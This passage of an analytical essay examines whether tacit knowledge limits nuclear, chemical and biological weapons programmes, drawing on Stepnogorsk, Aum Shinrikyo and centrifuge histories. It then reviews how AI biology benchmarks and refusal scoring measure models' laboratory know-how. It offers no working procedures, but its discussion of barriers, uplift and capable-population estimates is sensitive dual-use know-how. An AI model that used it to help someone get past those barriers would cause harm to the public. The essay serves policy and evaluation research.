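A better comparison is the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Dennis writes that its designers had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. They did not have to build an industry first, yet their first two tests failed, one with an explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing. But the designers had chosen to depart completely from the Los Alamos weapons, using new materials and techniques. Their failure is good evidence that experts with full documentation can get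 a new design wrong, but weaker evidence about whether they could have copied an old one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and Dennis says training one takes about ten years. The designers may well have been right, but they were describing the value of their own profession while it was shrinking.

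The argument is strongest for the sophisticated weapons that such experts design. Mackenzie and Spinardi say their research does not rule out a crude device, built fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. Tacit knowledge can also become less necessary over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory often depended on one technician with "golden hands", but today it buys a machine and trains people to use it. The idea of uninvention still has followers, and Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

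### Small teams that managed

Kemp (2014) is much less reassuring about enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s version of the gas centrifuge, the spinning machine that most enrichment plants now use, without foreign assistance or materials that other countries could withhold. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

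For this work Kemp also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He says technology was once a barrier but slowly stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. The machines a country needs for a simple weapon have not changed, while ordinary engineering and manufacturing have advanced far beyond them. In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year, and that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

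Summaries of the article count its cases differently. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 programmes and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. On either count, about two-thirds of the cases succeeded with minimal resources or no outside help, whereas none of Collins's laser builders had succeeded from written sources alone. Time and support probably explain the difference, because a national programme can pay engineers for years while they find out what the documents left out.

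Kemp still sees one difficulty, that states "must know how to run a research and development program". He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as places where political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held the work back. He and Braut-Hegghammer largely agree about those two failures, though he starts from the technology and she starts from the state. He also thinks export controls keep some value, because they limit access to better machines and add to the difficulties of governments that are already struggling. Jenkins adds that controls force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time on the problems that come up.

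Kemp's argument conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's than it first appears to. They wrote mainly about designing and building weapons, while he writes about making the material. They also claimed only that recreating lost skills would take work, not that it was impossible. Kemp's cases suggest that a small group of trained engineers with modern workshops can now manage that work for a simple centrifuge. Dennis takes a position between the two, saying that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

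### What so few cases can show

Kemp's cases are stronger evidence about centrifuges than about bombs. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons, and most countries with that ability have chosen not to build them. The small number of nuclear-armed states therefore does not show that the technical barriers are high, and a country's success with centrifuges does not show that it could finish a weapon.

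Secrecy distorts the record as well. Historians know much about Iraq's programme because Iraq lost a war, and about Libya's because Gaddafi gave it up. A programme that failed early and stayed hidden would be missing from any list, which would make success look more common than it was. The cases are also not fully independent, since Khan was involved in both Pakistan's success and Libya's failure. Braut-Hegghammer's two main cases are both failures, so they can show how weak institutions cause trouble but not how often a country overcomes it.

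We cannot measure from these histories how much documents helped, because nobody can rerun Pakistan's programme without the Chinese drawings. The histories do support the more limited conclusion that states with good documents still had to build an industry and train people, and that states able to do this often managed without much help.

All of these programmes, even Kemp's small teams, also had a government behind them that could pay salaries, build workshops and keep the police away. A private group would not have that support, and drawings would not replace it.

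The histories provide less evidence about advice that responds to questions. In the closest case, the Nth Country Experiment, the physicists could send Livermore's staff a written request for any calculation they thought of, and the staff answered only what they had asked. A chatbot may also mention things its user did not think to ask about, such as that the user is taking the wrong approach.

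## Chemical and biological programmes, and the dispute over tacit knowledge

A government that wants a nuclear weapon first has to make a scarce material in large, specialised plants. A biological weapons programme has no equivalent obstacle, because universities and drug companies use much of the same equipment. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University in Virginia, thinks analysts were wrong to conclude from this that biological weapons must be easy to make. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says they borrowed their focus on materials from thinking about nuclear weapons. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the Soviet and American programmes, and she concluded that the main obstacle was knowledge, and that documents contained only part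 of it.

If she is right, an AI model that writes good instructions supplies something struggling programmes already had. Other biosecurity researchers think she greatly overstates the barrier. Press coverage of AI and biological weapons revived the argument in 2026.

### The plant at Stepnogorsk

Her best-known example is a Soviet anthrax weapon, which a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the plant's staff could not make the weapon from the extensive protocols and samples they received. It took them five years to produce it. The gaps in their knowledge closed only when a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant, its people and the local conditions then took three years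 of experiments, which she appears to count within the five. The plant that was to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon also had protocols and samples, and it also needed the weapon's designers on site.

The Stepnogorsk case resembles that of the laser builders, who needed visits as well as papers. It is stronger evidence in one respect, because the staff at Stepnogorsk had samples to work from and the support of a state. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not say how long a comparable civilian plant would have taken to start production, so nobody can tell how much of the five years was due to missing know-how. The weapon that Stepnogorsk finally made also differed from the Russian original, so the staff had not learned to copy the original exactly and evidently did not need to.

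Her interviews add two longer delays. In the 1970s the Soviet Union founded a virus institute and hired leading virologists from a nearby university. They spent about five years learning skills that civilian research had not taught them, even though weapons scientists from another institute trained them. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough, although the programme had recruited from the country's best universities. These are recollections from long after the event, and feeling that one knows enough is a vague standard.

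Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also says that experience with one organism helps little with another, so a group that switches after a failure largely starts again. A second route is therefore less useful as a fallback. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

Former weapons scientists sometimes say their work would be easy to repeat until they go through it step by step. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether a terrorist group could make such a weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work from beginning to end, he thought at each stage of something else the group would have to know, or another specialist it would have to find, and he finally admitted that it was not so simple. Former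 American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

Experts do seem to forget how much they know, as the Moscow physicist did with his short thread. But the exercise may also have pushed the scientists towards her view, because almost any task looks harder once someone has listed its stages. A list of requirements also does not show how hard each one is to meet.

### Aum Shinrikyo

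The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, which allows a comparison within one organisation. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the most detailed study of its efforts. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the extended second edition. Danzig's team interviewed important members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned these members in detail about the biological work before. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

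Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes.

| | Chemical work | Biological work |
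|---|---|---|
| Relevant training | A chief scientist with a master's degree in organic chemistry | A leader who had studied virology, for work that involved bacteria |
| Main attacks | Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995 | Repeated releases in 1990 and 1993 |
| Known deaths | 20 | None |

A 1995 US Senate staff report, put online by the Federation of American Scientists, is the source for the chemist's degree. The death toll comes from *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that also published Danzig's study. For the subway attack alone, Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) counts 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital treatment. The chemical work only partly succeeded, since the cult had hoped to bring about an apocalypse.

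Danzig attributed the difference partly to the kind of knowledge each science requires. Biology, he said, requires a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The comparison is useful because the cult's leader, money and secrecy were much the same for both projects, but the training differed. Aum had an organic chemist for the chemistry, while the head of its biological work had the wrong specialism. The contrast may therefore reflect whom the cult had recruited as much as any difference between the two sciences.

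The biological programme also failed for too many reasons for anyone to isolate the role of tacit knowledge. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. He thinks the programme most likely failed at the beginning. If so, Aum never properly tested the later stages, and its record is weak evidence of how hard they would have been.

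Some of the causes were not technical. CNAS reports that Asahara's lieutenants exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him, much as Iraqi scientists had done with Saddam. Before its first releases in 1990, the cult tested one product on mice, saw no ill effects, and released it anyway. Later that year police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police had been "remarkably lax", according to Danzig's study, but the cult took the arrests as the start of a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological work until 1992.

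An AI adviser might have filled some of the gaps in a virologist's knowledge of bacteria. It would have been less useful to people who already had a test result and ignored it. Bleek warns that a future group may be less inept and notes that Aum kept trying after repeated failures. But he advises taking any lesson from such an odd case "with a grain of salt".

### Why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks instructions are not enough

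Since the 1980s, officials and analysts have predicted that one new technology after another would "de-skill" biological weapons, meaning that untrained people could make them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees the warnings about AI as the latest of these predictions. Her objection starts with the knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills, some of them unconscious, that they acquired through years of practice and pass on by working side by side for a long time, often without either person noticing. A team also develops knowledge that no single member has in full, and that knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits of work and reasoning can help its members learn from each other or stop them from doing so.

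She argues that nobody can possess all of this alone, yet repeating or adapting earlier work requires all of it. A new group could build up its own over time, and how quickly would depend on its starting expertise. But most secret programmes start with little relevant expertise, and the need to avoid detection pushes them to organise work in ways that make learning harder.

Whether her point about teams holds depends on the size of the project. A weapon that thousands of people developed together may well be beyond anyone who has only their papers. But someone who starts afresh with a smaller aim does not have to recover what the original team knew. Stepnogorsk ended up with a different weapon. Her claim that all these forms of knowledge are necessary therefore seems too strong for adaptation, though it may hold for exact replication.

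Second, she argues that no protocol is universal. Water, equipment, supplies and staff experience differ between laboratories, so the people who receive a protocol have to modify it. The cancer project supports this argument, since laboratories had to change two-thirds of the plans they started.

She also complains that most assessments of AI stop at the first stage of development, when someone designs or obtains a dangerous agent. Turning the agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each of which needs different expertise and can ruin the earlier work. The American and Soviet programmes both had agents fail partway through. Help with the first stage alone would therefore add little if the later stages remained difficult.

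She argues that users without basic skills cannot tell whether AI's advice is right. Even perfect advice would not give them manual skill or the judgement to adapt it to their own laboratory. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it by experiment. If she is right, AI should help experts more than novices.

She therefore wants governments to concentrate on stopping programmes from acquiring expertise and fitting their parts together. Export controls do this by forcing a secret programme to buy from many sources, so what it buys may not work together. Inspections can do it even when they find nothing, because the people running a programme may stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks if they fear a visit. She opposes regulating new technology as a first response, and wants researchers to study what working scientists can do with AI before anyone writes rules. That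 order makes sense if the barrier is high, but waiting for the studies could be dangerous if it is low or falling quickly.

### The case that the barrier is overrated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the American research institution RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey say they think safety assessments should stop assuming that tacit knowledge protects anyone. They warn that this assumption creates a false sense of security. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives by himself. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that he had no real scientific training, learned from the internet, and kept notes that were partly a laboratory record and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey claim that the operations he described were more complex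 than those biologists use when working with animal viruses.

Brent and McKelvey also point to past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. If people have already written down the supposedly tacit knowledge, an AI model can learn and repeat it. They break technical success into elements that a model could describe, and want benchmarks that test each one.

Finally, they questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because a conversation can show that advice is accurate but not that a novice would succeed with it. It also fits poorly with a later laboratory trial, described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in which LLMs gave novices no significant uplift.

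SecureBio, a non-profit that also writes tests of AI models' knowledge of virology, made a different case in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that people also use "tacit knowledge" to mean simple manual work, which makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

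| Kind of skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They say novices can acquire these because training material is widely available, people become competent within weeks, and many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They also point to how many people have already learned these skills. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM (an international competition in engineering living things), and a few teenagers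 have done successful experiments at home.

These figures show that people can learn laboratory work without rare talent. But most of those graduates had teachers, working equipment and colleagues who could tell them what had gone wrong. The teenagers' situation is closer to that of a person working alone, but nobody has counted those who tried at home and gave up.

Olvera takes nearly the opposite view of the same basic skills. She thinks even keeping a workspace clean enough depends on habits and perceptions that a beginner lacks. In her view, someone in an improvised laboratory would fail and might take weeks to find out why, if they ever did. Jia and colleagues also allow weeks or months for learning to recognise common failures, so the two accounts differ less on timing than in their conclusions. They disagree about whether a novice working alone would ever learn this, and about how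 much the delay matters, which depends on how patient the person is.

If the simplest route needs only foundational skills, as claimed, the last two rows of the table hardly matter. Otherwise, those rows describe the barrier, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples are relevant again. Outsiders will find the claim hard to check, because a public demonstration would tell people which route to choose.

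### What the lone attacker can tell us about biology

Brent and McKelvey compare the complexity of two kinds of work, but complexity is only one source of difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that living things also vary and respond to conditions nobody has measured. In her interview, she mentions biologists who say their cells look happy, a judgement they have learned to make but cannot easily explain.

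Aum's record also suggests that success in chemistry is weak evidence about biology, although the cult's uneven training makes the two harder to compare. The Norwegian case is more worrying than Aum in one way, because Danzig spoke of people with suitable training following a recipe, and this man had no such training. It shows that a determined amateur can learn a long technical procedure alone. How far this applies to biology depends on whether an amateur would get equally clear and quick feedback there.

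The case also supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Brent and McKelvey draw. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the attacker's notes show that following written instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and deal repeatedly with unexpected problems, and he acquired some know-how by doing so. This is evidence that a person can acquire know-how without a teacher or a laboratory, but not that know-how is unnecessary.

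### Counting the failures

Brent and McKelvey chose the attacker because he had succeeded, and nobody knows how many people have tried something similar and given up, hurt themselves or been caught. With enough attempts, someone may well succeed even at long odds, so his case can't show whether the usual chance of success is 1% or 50%. It does show that an untrained person can succeed, but few serious writers deny that.

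Cases of failure have the same weakness. If five groups each have a 30% chance of success, all five will fail 17% of the time, so five failures would not prove the task nearly impossible. When Bleek wrote, there were only two known non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, lists the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, so one of the two attempts killed people. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the letters are poor evidence about novices because the FBI attributed them to an experienced government scientist.

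Attacks are also rare for reasons other than difficulty. The practitioners Olvera interviewed think biological weapons are bad for most purposes, because attackers cannot aim or time them. Most people who want to cause harm have easier and more predictable means. These drawbacks give little protection against the unusual person who does want a biological weapon.

Olvera also reports two experts' very different estimates of the number of capable people in the United States. Each starts with a large population of trained biologists and multiplies it by the fractions with the necessary knowledge, equipment and access. Matt Sharkey of RAND arrives at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. Michael Montague starts with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry staff. He assumes one in ten has a crucial piece of knowledge, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred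 has long, unsupervised access. That leaves one in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people.

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 85. The two men disagreed mainly about how difficult one step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Montague's estimate may also be too low, because his fractions are probably not independent. People with the knowledge are more likely than average to work in laboratories with the equipment. Both experts started from people who already had training, so neither estimated how many novices could do it.

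### State programmes and small groups

The histories of state programmes can support either side. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that if governments with leading scientists and plenty of time struggled, a small secret group will do worse. This is persuasive where the group has the same goal, because it would have fewer specialists, less money and a stronger reason to hide.

But states wanted more than a small group might. Armies want reliable weapons that can be stored and mass-produced, and much of the trouble at Stepnogorsk came from moving production to a new plant. Someone satisfied with a cruder result might avoid some of these difficulties. Brent and McKelvey also write about contagious viruses, for which the quantity made is a poorer guide to the potential harm.

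States and small groups also each have advantages in learning. A state can pay people through years of failed experiments, as the centrifuge programmes Kemp studied did, and can send for the original designers. A small group usually can't do either, but it has no rival agencies and fewer managers to deceive. Aum had the disadvantages of both, because it had few specialists and nobody wanted to disappoint its leader. The state record is therefore more useful for showing which kinds of problem arise than for estimating how long a group with a different aim would need.

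### Different meanings of "tacit" and "success"

Part of the dispute is about how to define tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey define it as knowledge for a technical project that people cannot easily put into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, knowledge under this definition stops being tacit once somebody has expressed it. Anything an LLM can explain is then explicit, and the barrier posed by tacit knowledge shrinks whenever a model improves. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this reduces tacit knowledge to laboratory tips. She agrees that people can put one form of it into words, but says that other forms remain tacit.

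| | Tacit knowledge includes | Success means | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Knowledge held by people, teams and organisations | A working weapon, after every stage of development | State programmes and Aum |
| Brent and McKelvey | Only what people cannot easily put into words | In their test case, guidance that could produce a live virus | A lone attacker, written records and conversations with models |
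| Jia and colleagues | Everything from manual skill to expert judgement | A dangerous outcome by the simplest route | Training times and the number of people trained |

Several of these claims can be true together. A novice might learn basic techniques in a few weeks and still be unable to complete every stage of developing a weapon. Even if a model describes each stage accurately, its user might be unable to carry one out.

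The dispute is about collective tacit knowledge, one of Collins's three kinds. On the other two, everyone agrees that a model can supply what people could say but have not, and that reading does not replace practice. Jia and colleagues mention a similar category, knowledge that resides in coordinated groups, but say that it can in principle consist of the other two kinds. If so, a person could replace a team by learning its members' skills one at a time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, like Collins, thinks the group has something its members lack individually. The question matters greatly for a large programme, but perhaps hardly at all for a procedure that one person can finish alone.

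### Whether a novice can check the advice

Even if everyone agreed on definitions, they would still disagree about whether a novice can tell good AI advice from bad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a novice cannot. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that getting from genetic material to a working virus is harder than it sounds on paper. The article adds that a textbook alone cannot teach someone to recognise why an experiment failed and fix the next one.

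Her argument is strongest where mistakes stay hidden, because a beginner who can see that advice has failed can ask for better advice. A beginner who doesn't notice the failure might still ask a second model, but if both models were trained on the same flawed sources, they may make the same mistake.

The argument also weakens as advice improves, because users have fewer errors to catch. SecureBio and RAND staff reanalysed the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice. This supports her claim that novices follow bad advice, but it also means that missing tacit knowledge was not the only thing that held them back. Developers can correct wrong advice without doing laboratory work.

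## Testing whether a model's knowledge of procedures is sound

The easiest way to check a model's advice for errors is to read it, but the features that impress most readers are weak evidence that it is right. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of well-written text, so they write just as fluently when they are wrong. They can also make an answer longer without adding knowledge. A figure with a decimal place looks as if someone measured it, but a model can produce one with no measurement behind it.

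A better sign is text that states what each step assumes, what a correct intermediate result looks like and how to recognize a failure. A reader can then change the circumstances and check whether the instructions change sensibly.

### Two answers about tempering chocolate

Cooks temper chocolate so that it sets with a shine and breaks with a snap. Cocoa butter, the fat in chocolate, can set in several crystal forms, and only one gives this result. Suppose a beginner asks two models how to temper dark chocolate. The first model's instructions are to melt it to 45.0°C, cool it to 27.0°C, warm it to 31.5°C, and pour it into the moulds once it is smooth and glossy. These temperatures are reasonable. The second model's instructions give nearly the same temperatures in whole degrees, and include an explanation that cooling forms several kinds of crystal and the final warming melts the unwanted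 ones.

| | Thin answer | Knowledgeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the steps presuppose | Not stated | Chocolate that contains cocoa butter, a dry bowl, and a thermometer accurate to about a degree |
| A correct intermediate result | The chocolate is smooth and glossy | A thin film on a knife sets within about five minutes, with an even shine |
| How failure shows | Not stated | Streaks mean too few of the right crystals, and early thickening means too many crystals |
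| The beginner has milk chocolate | Repeats the same temperatures | Lowers the final temperature by a degree or two |
| The beginner has no thermometer | Tells him to estimate | Adds pieces of solid tempered chocolate to supply the right crystals, and relies on the knife test |

The thin answer's check is that the melted chocolate looks smooth and glossy, but it looks that way whether or not it is tempered. A check is useful only if a failed result would look different. The decimals in the temperatures are also misleading, because many kitchen thermometers are not that accurate and the chocolate doesn't need that precision. A model with sound knowledge should be able to identify which figures matter. The laboratory that passed on needlessly strict equations for its laser's electrodes could not do this.

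A model's instructions should also stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. If a beginner mentions that his bowl is blue and the model then gives different temperatures, it is probably reacting to the wording of the question.

Even the better text does not show that a reader would succeed. The reader's thermometer may be off by two degrees. He may accept a faintly streaked film because he has never seen a good one, or fill the moulds so slowly that the chocolate sets in the bowl. The model may also be paraphrasing a good cookbook, and then its answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a procedure that few people have described.

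The text could also have every good feature and still be wrong, because a false check reads much like a true one, and only someone who already knows about chocolate would notice the error. Researchers therefore also use questions with known answers, which let them score many models without having an expert read every reply.

### Finding a planted error

One way to write such questions is to spoil a working procedure. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. Its writers took published laboratory protocols, put a serious error into each, described the result and asked how to fix the procedure. In the original multiple-choice version, experts scored 79% and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81%.

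A person at a laboratory bench has no list of answers to choose from, so OpenAI made 108 of the questions open-ended. It describes this version in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model it released in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, below the 80th-percentile score of 54% among nineteen scientists who took the same version, all with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

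This is surprising, because Astra does better than most experts on tests that sound harder. The marking may explain some of it, since an open question can have several good answers and the answer key may list only one. Astra may also be worse at proposing a repair than at recognising one.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, describes BioLP-bench, a test that Ivanov published in 2024. A model taking the test has to find the mistake in a protocol that would make the experiment fail, while ignoring other changes that make no difference. A model that treats every unusual detail as an error will therefore do badly. The protocols cover 11 common techniques. The model answers in its own words, and another model grades the reply.

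In 2024, the expert baseline on BioLP-bench was 38%, and o1-preview scored 36%. Ivanov could afford only graduate students for the baseline, whereas LAB-Bench used scientists with doctorates. In the 2026 assessment, four openly available models, none of them among the strongest, scored 12.5% to 25.0%. OpenAI did not test Astra on BioLP-bench.

Models with similar scores on ProtocolQA can differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench, even though the two tests should measure much the same ability. Nobody seems to know why, and until someone does, it would be unwise to treat either score as a general measure of skill at finding errors.

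In its 2025 analysis *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI objects that ProtocolQA's errors are artificial and may not resemble real ones, and that anyone planning harm could look up the correct protocol. The test also does not cover hidden prerequisites, because its writers planted each error in something the protocol states. A model could find every planted error and still fail to identify what the original protocol leaves out.

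A newer test, BenchBench-Protocol, comes closer to the missing part. It takes its tasks from changes that scientists actually made to published protocols, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a paper about scientists' real requests to AI agents. Benchling, the laboratory-software company that built the test, reports in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that Claude Opus 5 did best with 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 with 47.1%. The models gave answers that sounded sensible but missed how experiments behave. Some assumed, for example, that a measurement translates directly into a result. Someone who only reads the answer would find these mistakes hard to notice.

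### Diagnosing a failed experiment

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for one wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to SecureBio, the questions focus on methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material.

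For the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions from their own specialities. They averaged 22.1% with access to the internet but not to LLMs or colleagues. Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench, because it is meant to test practical know-how and its writers tried to avoid questions whose answers are online.

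| When | Result on VCT |
|---|---|
| 2025, when SecureBio published the test | The leading model outscored 94% of the experts |
| April 2026 | An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's test and 57.8% in SecureBio's |

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports a similar jump in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), with its models going from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. Progress may have slowed since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the version OpenAI released in November, and no clear improvement in biology.

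The expert average of 22% makes virologists look worse than they are because, as in the chain of steps described earlier, one error spoils the whole result. If a question has seven statements and the judgements are independent, someone who judges 81% of statements correctly gets about 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 92% correctly gets about 56%. On these assumptions, Astra's accuracy on individual statements is 11 percentage points higher than the average expert's. That lead is still substantial, but smaller than a score two and a half times as high suggests.

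The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. In practice, a virologist whose experiment fails can look at it again, ask a colleague and run another test the next day. VCT shows that models can beat specialists at diagnosing a problem from a written description in a short time, but it doesn't show whether they would also do better over a week in the laboratory.

### Questions from unpublished experience

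Because a model may have read a published protocol and discussions of what goes wrong with it, OpenAI commissioned two sets of questions that do not appear online. The first, built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions covering every stage of making a biological threat. Some answers should be obscure to anyone outside the field, because finding them requires knowing the right people, and others should be known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. The experts' most common answer was correct on 80% of the questions.

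For the second set, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused, and other experts reviewed the work. Twelve scientists took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. With so few people, that figure depends heavily on the third-best score.

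Astra scored 63.3% on the Gryphon questions and 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI thinks the Gryphon questions may be saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate better models from worse ones, and that TroubleshootingBench is approaching that point. OpenAI is considering retiring both.

OpenAI describes the questions as tests of tacit knowledge, but an expert had to put the knowledge into words to write each question and its answer. Most of it is therefore what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but usually don't. High scores are good evidence that models can supply unwritten details of this kind, which the laser builders lacked when they had only the circuit diagram. Written questions cannot test bodily skill, so the scores are not evidence about it.

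Scientists can also keep the answers secret by asking about experiments whose results they have not published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a new OpenAI test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for the test. The estimates are checked against what happened in the laboratory, so a model cannot score well by sharing a mistaken belief with the experts. But with so few results, the test can detect only large differences between models.

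### How refusals change the score

Models sometimes refuse questions that look dangerous, which makes their scores hard to interpret because a model that refuses may or may not have known the answer. OpenAI reports one score that gives no credit for refusals and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct. The adjusted score is an upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had answered every question.

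| Test | Expert baseline | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Gryphon questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The baseline is the 80th-percentile expert, except for the Gryphon questions, where it is the experts' most common answer. The way refusals are scored matters most for that set. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same replies put Astra well below the experts or somewhat above them, depending on how refusals are scored.

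A later release shows that Astra's 90% was closer to its true score than its 63.3%. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), it is Astra with a different limit on what it will answer and no further training. It scored 78.3% on the Gryphon questions when refusals earned no credit, and 85.0% when they did. The first score is 15 points above Astra's 63.3%, and because both models have the same knowledge, the gain came from answering more questions. Astra's 90% was still slightly too high, because it would have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. The true figure is probably between 78% and 85%, close to the expert baseline.

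Even small differences in test conditions can affect a model's score. Infobae also reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been able to search the web during the test, unlike the models it was compared with.

### Novices with and without LLMs

In all these tests, the model answers alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether novices could get useful answers out of models. The study came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including VCT and LAB-Bench, and were "in silico", meaning that all the work took place on computers.

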